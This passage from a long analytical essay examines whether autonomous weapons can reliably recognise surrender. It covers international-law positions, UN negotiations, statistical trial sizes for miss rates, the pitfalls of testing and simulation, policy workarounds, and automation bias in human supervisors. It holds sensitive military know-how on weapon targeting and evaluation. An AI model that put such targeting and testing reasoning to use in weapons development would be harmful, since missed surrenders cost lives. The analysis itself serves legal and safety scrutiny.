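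Sari compares two kinds of weapon, modelled on real Israeli systems. The Harpy is a drone that circles over an area, looks for radar signals that match its library of enemy air defences, and dives into the source. The signal it detects is the feature that makes the object a target, so identifying the target requires little further judgement. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off its attack. The second weapon resembles the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that can recognise types of target from camera images. Sari imagines a version that searches for several kinds of vehicle, ranks those it finds and tracks one until impact. It relies on learned visual features, which may not match the legal category exactly, and time passes between its first identification and the strike.

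A weapon that targeted infantry would have a harder task than one that targeted radars. A radar is either transmitting or silent, but no single measurement distinguishes a soldier who is still fighting from one who has surrendered. The operator could determine in advance that enemy soldiers are lawful targets, but could not know whether a particular soldier would have surrendered by the time of the strike. On Sari's analysis, how often the machine fails to recognize a surrender therefore affects whether the attacker has met his legal duty.

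Sari does not think a human must always make this final check. He thinks a system can apply the legal presumption in cases of doubt by holding fire when its confidence is too low. For surrender, this works only if the confidence score reflects whether the person is surrendering and is well calibrated.

Under Sari's argument, the human baseline also has some legal weight. If people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires their involvement, other things being equal. If an army has a working video link and an operator who recognizes surrender better than the software does, it would normally have to use the operator. It could leave the whole task to the machine if involving a person would cause a delay that destroyed the military advantage, provided the machine could verify targets well enough and the benefit outweighed the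 likely humanitarian harm. Sari sets no number for "well enough" because he agrees with Schmitt and Schauss that it varies.

### The Red Cross position

The ICRC starts from the same gap between activation and strike but reaches a different conclusion. In its position paper, first published in October 2025 and updated by March 2026, it holds that only humans may determine whether an attack is lawful. Since nobody intervenes after activation, the user must make that judgement beforehand and ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers them, throughout the area and period of operation. The user must also allow for foreseeable changes between that judgement and any strike.

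Taken literally, this would require perfection. If a weapon failed to recognize only 1 percent of surrenders and encountered 50, it would have about a 40 percent chance of missing at least one, assuming independent errors, so no user could ensure that all its strikes would be lawful. But elsewhere the ICRC asks users to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty" and to understand its risk of error, which implies that some risk is acceptable, though the ICRC does not specify how much.

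Predictability matters as much to the ICRC as a low error rate. It would ban weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and compares using them to firing blind. It is particularly concerned about software that keeps learning after activation. A good test result would be little help with such a weapon, because the software might have changed by the time it is used in combat.

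The ICRC thinks judging targets in advance is more realistic for warships, radars and tanks, whose legal status rarely changes, than for people. To a sensor, a soldier laying down his rifle and raising his hands may look much like one about to bring the rifle to his shoulder. A wounded man may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently from pain, or move towards the enemy to get medical help.

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, with no exception for accurate ones. It cites the significant risk of violations and an ethical objection to such weapons. Proof of a very low miss rate would weaken the first ground but not the second, so no test result alone could change the ICRC's position.

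It points to landmines as a precedent. States restricted them in 1980 and again in 1996, and in 1997 most states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines. The comparison supports the ICRC's view that restrictions can prove too weak. It is less persuasive about accuracy, because an autonomous weapon might learn to recognise surrender, which an ordinary mine cannot do.

Sari's more basic objection is that if humans must complete every legal assessment before activation, and verification requires a specific target that does not yet exist, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. The ICRC does not accept that conclusion, since it would allow such weapons against some objects. Sari also doubts that anyone can separate technical tasks from legal ones as the ICRC wants. A machine that matches an image to a target profile at a set level of confidence is already carrying out part of the legal duty to verify.

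The ICRC could answer that users can largely ensure that targets are lawful by choosing the setting. If a weapon attacks only warships in a stretch of sea with no other ships, almost anything it strikes will be a lawful target. This answer is reasonable for ships but fails for infantry, because a soldier may surrender in any setting. For weapons that target people, both positions therefore require a person or machine to check for surrender just before the strike. The ICRC does not believe a machine can do this reliably. Sari's argument allows a machine to do it once it is good enough, but no state can publicly show that its weapon is good enough without a published miss rate for surrender.

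### The UN negotiations

States have been discussing these questions in a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 UN treaty. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), states asked the group in 2023 to agree by consensus on elements of an "instrument" but did not decide whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair then produced a draft, which delegates revised repeatedly.

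Sari describes the draft of 5 June 2026. Under paragraph 11, states must use autonomous weapons only in accordance with the law of war. Paragraph 12 calls for human judgement and control, but not constant direct control, and the appropriate level depends on the context and on the weapon's characteristics and capabilities. A less reliable weapon could therefore need closer supervision. The provisions Sari sets out contain no accuracy figure, and he complains that the draft does not indicate which parts of verification a machine may perform.

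One clause calls for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari thinks it could mean either that a person must make every legal judgement, as the ICRC holds, or only that a person must answer for how the judgements are made. A weapon that checks for surrender by itself might be acceptable under the second reading but not the first.

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text, which defines the weapons, as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. By then more than 70 states regarded the group's work as a basis for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group, counted 98 states in favour of binding rules halfway through the existing treaty's review conference in Geneva in November (*98 States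 support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

The conference still did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. Decisions require consensus, and Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status remain open. The experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

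The reported decision concerns procedure and sets no standard for reliability or prediction. For now, each government has to work out, mainly through its own weapons reviews, how well the existing rules require a weapon to recognise surrender.

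## How a reliability claim is tested

If a government decides that an autonomous weapon may miss at most 1 percent of surrenders, its weapons reviewers need a trial that a worse weapon would probably fail. Such a trial is large but practical for a limit of about 1 percent, and impossible for extremely low limits. At any limit, the result means little if the trial differs too much from the war in which the army will use the weapon.

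### A trial with no misses

The simplest trial presents the system with a series of real signals and fails it at the first miss. Let m be the highest acceptable miss rate. If a system misses a share m of signals, independently each time, the probability that it recognises n signals in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. Testers usually want this probability to be at most 5 percent, so that a system at the limit rarely passes by luck. Setting (1 − m)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

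n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m).

| Highest acceptable miss rate | Signals needed without a miss | Encounters needed if 5% contain a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 580 |
| 1% | 299 | 5,980 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59,900 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 599,120 |

When the miss rate m is low, the number of signals needed is roughly 3 divided by m. The last column applies if testers wait for signals to occur naturally. They can avoid most of that wait by staging surrenders, but they still need encounters without a signal to measure false recognitions.

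If the system passes, testers can state with 95 percent confidence that its miss rate is below m. The probability that this claim is true may not be 95 percent, because it depends partly on how likely the claim was to be true before the trial. If manufacturers submitted 100 designs that all missed slightly more than 1 percent of surrenders, about five would pass the 299-signal trial even though all were unacceptable.

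Many good systems also fail the trial. A system that misses 0.5 percent of signals, half the limit, has a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 signals without a miss.

### Allowing for some misses

A larger trial can allow a few misses. If testers allow k misses, they need enough signals that a system with miss rate m would have only a 5 percent chance of missing k or fewer. The binomial formula gives the exact condition:

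Σ [n! / (i! (n − i)!)] × mⁱ × (1 − m)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k.

The table gives the results for a limit of 1 percent.

| Misses allowed | Signals needed | Highest miss rate in the trial that passes | Chance that a system with a true miss rate of 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% | 39% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 0.48% | 57% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 0.59% | 77% |

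A system that misses 10 of 1,000 signals has a measured miss rate of 1 percent, but this does not show that its true miss rate is below 1 percent. The measured rate has to be well below the limit because a system can perform better in a test than its true rate by chance.

Testers must choose the number of allowed misses before they start. If they plan for 299 signals but extend the trial to 473 after one miss and to 628 after a second, a system that misses 1 percent of signals has three chances to pass. Each row of the table on its own has a 5 percent risk of passing such a system, but the extensions raise the overall risk to about 9 percent.

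### Comparing a machine with people

Comparing a machine with soldiers takes more cases because both miss rates are uncertain. Suppose the machine's true miss rate is p₁ and the soldiers' is p₂. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection, which statisticians call power. If the machine misses 5 percent of surrenders and soldiers miss 10 percent, each group needs about 430. If the machine misses 8 percent, each needs about 3,200, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the difference. Even with these numbers, one trial in five would fail to detect a real advantage.

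If testers already knew that soldiers miss exactly 10 percent, they could detect the 5-point advantage with about 240 machine cases and no soldiers. Nobody has that figure, and choosing which soldiers to measure is also a problem. The 430 human cases should come from many different soldiers.

Officials could instead test whether the machine is at most slightly worse than soldiers, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test. If they would accept a miss rate up to 2 percentage points above the soldiers', and the true rates are again 5 percent for the machine and 10 percent for soldiers, about 170 cases per group would be enough. This test needs fewer cases because it supports a weaker claim, since a machine that passes might still miss more surrenders than soldiers do.

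### Driving and very rare failures

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) uses the same zero-failure formula to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so even a very dangerous car can travel a long way without killing anyone.

| What the cars must show, with 95% confidence | Miles, for deaths | Miles, for reported crashes |
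|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human rate, after a test with no failures | 275 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than the human rate, with 80% power | 11 billion | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. The distances are so large because the precision of an estimate depends on how many failures testers observe. To estimate a failure rate to within 20 percent with 95 percent confidence, they need about 96 failures, since (1.96/0.2)² = 96. If a weapon fails to recognize 1 percent of surrenders, testers would need about 9,600 surrenders to observe that many failures.

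Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic, because the figures depend on the human death rate being known. But that rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that matched human drivers when its trial began might be worse than them by the end.

In a December 2025 mailing-list exchange, the software researcher Derek Jones called the calculation that driving 8.8 billion miles would take 400 years "just silly", since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would need only 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that a large fleet can show that cars already on the road have been safe, but Kalra and Paddock asked how anyone could justify putting them there. The same problem applies to a weapon whose reliability can be shown only by using it in a war.

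With a colleague, Strigini had made the more general argument decades earlier. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in civil aircraft. If engineers know nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

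t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have an even chance of running another billion hours without failure, it must already have run for a billion, which is about 114,000 years. By a similar calculation, a weapon that has recognised 299 surrenders in a row has about an even chance of recognising all of the next 299.

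Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether other evidence could fill the gap. If all n products built with a development method have succeeded and engineers know nothing else about the method, the probability that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 90 percent after eight successes. Mathematical proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. For surrender, that description would have to define every way a frightened person might give up. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not nearly enough to meet the most demanding requirements.

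These arguments still allow a weapon's miss rate to be tested. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny that they proposed a fixed limit on what tests can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can gather. An army could stage 299 surrenders, and probably 2,995, so testing can support a claim that a weapon matches careful soldiers. But an army could not realistically stage the 3 million needed to show a miss rate below one in a million, and no finite trial could show a miss rate of zero.

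### How a trial can mislead

The table for surrender trials and Kalra and Paddock's calculation both assume that each case is an independent draw from the conditions the system will meet in use, and that neither the system nor those conditions will change. Strigini says such assumptions are normally wrong, but thinks the calculation is still useful because it shows how little the evidence would prove even in the best case.

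The mix of test cases can change the measured accuracy even when every measurement is correct. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that correctly identifies 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs finds it 94 percent accurate, while one who uses 900 dogs and 100 cats finds it 86 percent accurate. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, the program's accuracy is 90.7 percent. A surrender trial in which every actor drops his rifle and raises both arms has the same problem if many real surrenders look different.

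Repeated or related cases make a trial look larger than it is. Suppose testers film 300 surrenders in 30 sessions of ten, with the same actors, light and background throughout each session. If the system always gets a whole session right or wrong, the trial contains only 30 independent tests. Thirty successes without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the miss rate is below 9.5 percent, while 300 independent successes would show that it is below 1 percent. Real correlations are usually weaker, so the correct limit would lie between these two figures.

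Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, accept that successive classifications by a car's software are at best approximately independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for this dependence and finds that consecutive failures require more additional testing than isolated ones. Testers should still repeat some scenes, because the best models in *Humanity's First Exam* were much less accurate when they had to be right every time. Repeated scenes measure consistency and cannot replace new ones.

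A log that doesn't separate needless interventions from missed ones can hide how often a system fails to act when it should. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, a monitor that can override a car's driving software makes 50,000 decisions, with two needless interventions and two missed ones. A log that recorded only "four failures" would give an error rate of 0.008 percent. But if only 200 of the decisions had called for an intervention, the monitor would have missed 1 percent of them. Salako and Muhammad find that even an attempt to interpret such a log cautiously can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

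In war, an opponent studies the system and adapts to it. People who are surrendering want to be recognised, so this adaptation mainly affects false recognitions. If troops fake surrender to stop the weapon from firing, and its users respond by requiring stronger evidence of surrender, neither error rate from the trial will still apply.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) argues that military operating conditions are much harder to describe in advance than driving conditions, because adversaries are trying to disrupt the operations. For driving, engineers can describe most conditions by weather, type of road and speed.

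*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that tests support a reliability claim only for the version of the software tested. After a miss, engineers will want to repair the fault and count the earlier successes towards the new version. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the system. Developers can easily run the new version on recordings from the old trial, but if they used those recordings to make the repair, a good score is only weak evidence that the new version is reliable.

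Restarting the test from zero after a change may be too strict if the change is small. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) develops a method for driverless cars that carries over some evidence when the software or its surroundings change. The method requires a justified belief about how the failure rates before and after the change are related. Testers could probably justify such a belief after correcting a spelling mistake in a menu, but they could not after installing a newly trained recognition model.

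Some systems' behaviour can change without a software update. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they often rely on assumptions that do not hold for AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals over many steps and may keep a memory. In one scenario, an agent maintains a picture of a military operation and passes its own guesses to the next shift along with its observations. Its behaviour changes as the guesses accumulate, but the version number stays the same, so nobody orders a new test. The study concerns command systems, and recognition software in a weapon could be simpler and easier to keep unchanged. But a weapon that stored records of faked surrenders, and became less likely to classify later surrenders as real, would have the same problem.

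Test results also may not hold in a new setting. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability at one site from tests at the other. Similarly, testing whether a system recognizes surrender by soldiers in summer uniforms gives little assurance that it will do so when they wear white winter camouflage.

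### Testing each condition separately

Stratified testing deals with the problem of the mix. Testers divide encounters into conditions, measure the miss rate in each, and weight the results by how often each condition occurs in use:

overall miss rate = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula for driverless cars. Suppose a weapon fails to recognize the surrender of 2 percent of people who raise both arms and 20 percent of people who signal in other ways. If 95 percent of the actors in a trial raise both arms, the measured miss rate is 2.9 percent. If only 60 percent of surrendering soldiers raise both arms in the field, the true rate is 9.2 percent. Testers who recorded the rate for each kind of signal separately could correct the estimate without running another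 trial.

The weights are hard to find for a war that has not started. To get weights, Wiesbrock builds a model of the setting from how often each feature occurs and simple rules about how features depend on one another, such as warmer weather in summer. He demonstrates it on automatic trains, which run on known tracks past known signals. A model of surrender would need figures for how many people give up at night, in groups or while wounded, and these may change during the war. Reweighting also cannot account for a signal that nobody staged, such as the cardboard sign that Russian soldiers held up to a Ukrainian robot.

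Separate claims for each condition require many more signals. Three levels of light, two distances and two postures make 12 combinations, which need 3,588 signals at 299 each. If the true miss rate is just over 1 percent in all 12, there is about a 46 percent chance that the system passes in at least one by luck. Adding clothing, weather and type of weapon soon makes full coverage impossible. The Department of Defense acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing "has become challenging" for many AI components.

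### Searching for faults

Testers can also deliberately look for situations where the system is likely to fail. Developers of driverless cars favour this approach, called scenario-based testing, because waiting for rare dangers on the road takes so long. Zhao and colleagues show that it finds some faults sooner than random testing and others later. The same argument applies to weapons. With 300 trials, for example, testers could choose cases in proportion to how often they occur in use, or give 30 trials to each of ten conditions.

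| Fault | Share of all surrenders missed | Chance that proportional trials find it | Chance that equal trials find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affects 10% of cases in a condition that makes up 1% of use | 0.1% | 26% | 96% |
| Affects 1% of cases in a condition that makes up 90% of use | 0.9% | 93% | 26% |

Running the same number of trials in each condition is much more likely to reveal the fault in the rare condition, but it usually misses the fault that would kill nine times as many people. Zhao and colleagues add that many software faults almost never cause failures. In a classic study of large IBM systems, many faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Littlewood and Strigini put the share of such faults at about a third, while Zhao and colleagues put it at over 60 percent. A team could repair hundreds of them without making the system much safer.

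Testers can calculate a miss rate from a list of completed scenarios, however long, only if they know how common each scenario is and the cases within each one are representative.

In adversarial testing, people try to deceive the system. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) lists questions that testers should ask about a weapon that targets people by their faces, posture or behaviour. These include whether the weapon can recognise that someone is surrendering, wounded or otherwise out of action, and whether it still works when people use disguises, camouflage or decoys.

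If a team tries 1,000 disguises and one fools the system, the failure rate in combat could be much higher than 0.1 percent, because an enemy who discovers that disguise can use it every time. One success can be enough reason to keep a weapon out of service. A search that finds no such disguise is weaker evidence, because the result depends on the team's skill, time and knowledge of the system, and an enemy may have more of all three.

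### Simulation

Simulation can supply cases that are too numerous or dangerous to stage, including surrenders under live fire. But running more simulations only gives a more precise estimate of how the system performs in the simulator.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures for a driverless car. The car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4 percent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 percent). They want to be 95 percent confident that the two estimates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but reach only 83 percent. Doubling the number of simulations raises this to only 91 percent. They then improve the simulator, which produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9 percent) and passes the check.

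In 50,000 runs, the improved simulator gave a near-miss rate between 2.7 and 3.0 percent, while the real data are compatible with anything from about 1.8 to 5 percent. Quoting only the simulated range would greatly exaggerate how much the team knew about the real car. Zhao and colleagues therefore require separate evidence that the simulator is realistic, and continued comparison with real data after release.

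Checking a simulator against a field trial is weakest when failures are rare. If a weapon recognises all 50 surrenders in a field trial, a simulator in which it never fails will match that result, however unrealistic the simulated people are. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, and that the main doubts were now whether the test equipment could be trusted and whether the rule for scoring answers was correct. A simulator's designers have to decide how people surrender, and a weapon trained on the same assumptions will probably do well in the simulation.

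Simulation is still useful for finding faults. If the weapon fails to recognize a simulated man whenever a wall hides one of his arms, testers can stage that scene with an actor and see whether the fault also occurs outside the simulation.

### Monitoring after release

Richard and colleagues conclude that tests before release cannot support broad claims about how an AI agent will behave in military use. They think tests can support narrower claims about a defined role and setting once methods mature, but that some of the evidence can come only from use. Commanders would then have to keep reconsidering whether to field a system. Each piece of test evidence would expire under specified conditions, and a named person or body would be responsible for any remaining uncertainty.

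Monitoring a weapon for missed surrenders has a serious drawback, because each miss may be a death. Suppose commanders will suspend a weapon if it misses at least three of 60 surrenders. If the true miss rate is 1 percent, they will suspend it by chance about 2 percent of the time. If the rate has risen to 5 percent, the rule has only a 58 percent chance of catching the change. A lower threshold would catch it sooner but would more often suspend weapons whose miss rate had not risen.

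The count will also be incomplete. Salako and Muhammad explain that when a safety monitor makes a car brake, a safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary, since nobody saw what would have happened without it. With a weapon, the attack removes the evidence. If the weapon holds fire, observers can watch whether the man throws away his rifle or starts shooting. If it kills him, they have only the footage from before the shot, and if the camera missed his signal, they may record the attack as correct. Field records are therefore likely to show false recognitions more reliably than missed surrenders.

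A safer way to collect real evidence is to run the software alongside human operators without letting it control a weapon, so that a miss by the software would not kill anyone. Analysts could compare its output with what people on the other side did, but they would still have to wait for enough surrenders. Even the 250 or so prisoners that Ukraine reported taking in Operation Vivaldi would be fewer than the 299 needed for a 1 percent claim. Whole units apparently surrendered together, so their signals would count as far fewer than 250 independent tests.

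## Restricting use where recognition is unreliable

An army that cannot show a low miss rate everywhere may still be able to use an autonomous weapon where few people surrender. If a share s of the people the weapon encounters have surrendered, and it fails to recognize a share m of those surrenders, it will attack a surrendered person in s × m of its encounters. If officials accept at most one such attack per 1,000 encounters, the miss rate m can be no higher than 0.001 / s. The table gives this limit for four settings with invented values of s, and shows how large a trial without misses would have to be to establish with 95 percent confidence that the weapon meets it.

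| Setting | Share who have surrendered | Highest acceptable miss rate | Staged surrenders needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounded infantry position | 20% | 0.5% | 598 |
| Town under attack | 5% | 2% | 149 |
| Front line where surrender is rare | 1% | 10% | 29 |
| Submerged submarines | 0.1% | Any | None |

This calculation limits the total harm but does not protect each person equally. A soldier who gives up where surrender is rare could be 20 times as likely to die as one in the surrounded position. Anyone who thinks every surrendered soldier has the same right to protection would also want a maximum miss rate wherever people might surrender.

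### Four workarounds

Sparrow examines four policies that might let armed forces use weapons that are poor at recognising surrender. The simplest is to have a human controller check for surrender before approving an attack. But this gives up two of the main advantages of autonomy, speed and independence from communications. If the weapon requires approval for every attack, it is no longer autonomous under the usual definition. If it requires approval only when its classification is uncertain, it can still attack people whose surrender it failed to recognise.

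Another policy is to restrict the weapon's targets or its munitions. John Canning, an early advocate of this approach in American policy debates, suggested several versions, and Sparrow finds a problem with each:

- *Attack only unmanned systems.* Nobody has to recognise the surrender of a machine with no one inside, but the weapon must be able to tell a robotic tank from a crewed one. Armed forces would also have little reason to buy a weapon that could fight only other robots.
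- *Attack only forces that are firing.* People who are shooting have clearly not surrendered. However, enemy troops would soon learn to stop firing when the weapon came near, which would be lawful and not perfidious. The weapon could suppress enemy fire this way, but it could not attack troops who were moving or holding an important position.
- *Attack equipment instead of people.* Canning imagined robots that destroy rifles with diamond-tipped saws. In practice, a shot that disables a tank's gun may kill the crew, and a hit on a naval gun may hole the ship.
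- *Use only non-lethal munitions.* Rubber bullets can kill if they hit the temple, and gas can suffocate people with asthma. Surrendered soldiers also have a right not to be attacked with these weapons.

The last two policies lower W, the harm of attacking someone who has surrendered, but do not make a missed surrender less likely. With a lower W, the weapon could act on weaker evidence, although the duty to check for surrender remains.

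Electronic surrender beacons would shift part of the task of recognition to the person surrendering. Every military unit would carry a transmitter that sends an agreed signal on an agreed frequency, and autonomous weapons would spare anyone who switched one on. As a partial precedent, some medical ships and aircraft already supplement the red cross with light and radio signals, according to the ICRC. The newer digital emblem, which the ICRC's *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (2026) describes, would mark protected computer systems and does not signal surrender.

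Sparrow thinks surrender beacons are plausible for aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles, less plausible for every infantry unit, and wildly implausible for insurgents. They would also replace visual recognition only if armies agreed that no other signal of surrender counted. A soldier whose beacon was lost or had a dead battery could then not surrender to a machine. Sparrow considers it an open question whether this would be acceptable. Such a rule comes close to an order that there be no survivors, but no policy can guarantee that every attempt to surrender succeeds.

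*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* describes technology that might carry such signals. Its Whiteflag protocol records messages on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, and lets the recipient verify the sender. It can also encrypt messages, which could help soldiers whose own side would shoot them for surrendering. But beacons do not solve the problem of feigned surrender, because a verified sender may not mean what he sends. The paper suggests new legal restrictions on deliberately deceiving such systems. It includes images from trials in which software labelled a white flag, a person with hands behind the head, and two people with raised hands and a rifle lying apart from them. The images show that the idea is feasible, but they do not provide a miss rate.

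Sparrow sees most promise in confining autonomous weapons to kinds of warfare in which surrender is rare or easy to recognise. He gives the example of the American Mk 60 CAPTOR, a mine that released a torpedo and was designed to attack only submerged enemy submarines. Submarines often surrender by surfacing, so the mine was very unlikely to hit one that had surrendered, though a crew that surrendered by underwater telephone would have had no protection. However, this policy excludes autonomous weapons from much of the fighting on land, including infantry combat in towns and jungle.

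### The time between launch and impact

The need for recognition also depends on how long the weapon operates by itself. Sparrow compares weapons on a "tight leash" with those on a "long leash". A weapon on a tight leash strikes soon after launch and selects from a few targets that a person is already watching, so that person can check for surrender before launching it.

Sparrow gives the example of a torpedo that homes in on a ship by sonar after launch. A heavyweight torpedo may travel for 30 or 40 minutes at maximum range, and the enemy ship could surrender during that time. Sparrow considers sinking such a ship a tragedy but not a war crime. If the ship was a legitimate target at launch and had given no sign of surrender, he does not hold the person who fired responsible. He also does not think it unethical to use a torpedo that cannot recognise surrender.

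A weapon on a long leash, such as an underwater drone programmed to attack all military shipping in a wide area, may travel or wait for a long time and attack targets that nobody had singled out at launch. Suppose 1 percent of the enemy troops who are still fighting surrender each hour. The chance that a target who was fighting at launch has since surrendered is about 0.08 percent after five minutes, 0.7 percent after 40 minutes, and nearly 10 percent after ten hours.

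The share of surrendered people in the area may grow more slowly than this, because soldiers who surrender are normally taken away as prisoners. If their captors collect them after two hours, the share levels off at about 2 percent. If the weapon operates far behind enemy lines, where nobody collects them, the share keeps rising. A time limit therefore matters most where an army has no troops nearby, and these are also the places where it has the most reason to send an autonomous weapon.

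Sparrow gives two reasons to doubt the view that autonomous weapons can be given wide latitude if the overall chance of hitting someone who has surrendered is low enough. First, the duty to take precautions may be owed to each person under attack, and a calculation made before launch does not check whether that particular person has surrendered. Second, the ban on denying quarter may require armies to preserve the opportunity to surrender, not just to avoid denying it on purpose.

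There is another difficulty if launching the weapon counts as attacking everyone it might strike. If it could strike any of 100 units, each with an independent 1 percent chance of having surrendered, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one has. The commander would then probably be attacking a surrendered unit, even if the weapon never found that unit. One could avoid this result by saying that the weapon launches its own attacks later, but Sparrow points out that this makes it less clear who is responsible for them.

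The law on mines contains one explicit time limit, in a 1907 treaty that forbids drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour. But anti-tank mines and some moored naval mines are lawful, although they can wait much longer and cannot recognise surrender, so Sparrow doubts that the comparison with mines settles how long an autonomous weapon may operate. He remains undecided about long periods because he can see the case for accepting a low enough risk, but still feels it would be wrong to launch a weapon that might strike months later whether or not its target had surrendered.

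### What a human supervisor can catch

Human supervision does not make it safe to give a weapon wide autonomy if the weapon refers only doubtful cases, because the supervisor never sees the surrenders that the system misclassifies with high confidence.

Suppose a weapon encounters 1,000 people, 50 of whom have surrendered. It recognises 40 of the surrenders and holds fire. It refers 100 doubtful cases to an operator, including seven surrenders. It attacks the other 860 people without referring them, and three of them have surrendered. An operator who judged every referred case correctly would save the seven. Giving the operator more training, a better screen or more time would not save the other three, because the operator never sees their cases.

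To save them, the operator would have to approve every attack. He would review 960 cases instead of 100, and the machine would be wrong in only three of the additional 860. It is hard to stay alert for such rare errors. People also tend to rely too much on automated advice, which psychologists call automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review that found more errors from this bias when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving a weapon's recognition of surrender may therefore make its operator less likely to catch the surrenders it still misses.

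Kahn and colleagues tested automation bias in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or enemy. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. When the AI advice was wrong in the easier trials, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

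This is encouraging for military training, but the cadets volunteered, and the public had taken the test three years earlier. The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of AI-advised trials, but this figure is hard to interpret because it apparently includes people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. More importantly for surrender, the experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no alert. A supervisor who sees only doubtful cases is exposed to this kind of error.

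Experts in other fields also follow wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but in 7 percent of cases it led them to replace a correct judgement with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it made the experts rely more on the AI, and their errors became larger. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors judged teaching questions with AI suggestions. When the AI was wrong, they were wrong 66 percent of the time, against 75.5 percent for participants recruited online. Some would have been wrong anyway, but people who saw no suggestions made significantly fewer errors on the same questions.

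Explanations from the AI may not help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), they increased reliance on the AI mainly when it was wrong, and hardly changed overall accuracy. Advice can also discourage people from admitting doubt, which is a problem when an operator cannot tell whether a man has surrendered. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and participants earned money for accuracy. Payment made them more likely to override the AI, but they still admitted doubt less often than people without advice.

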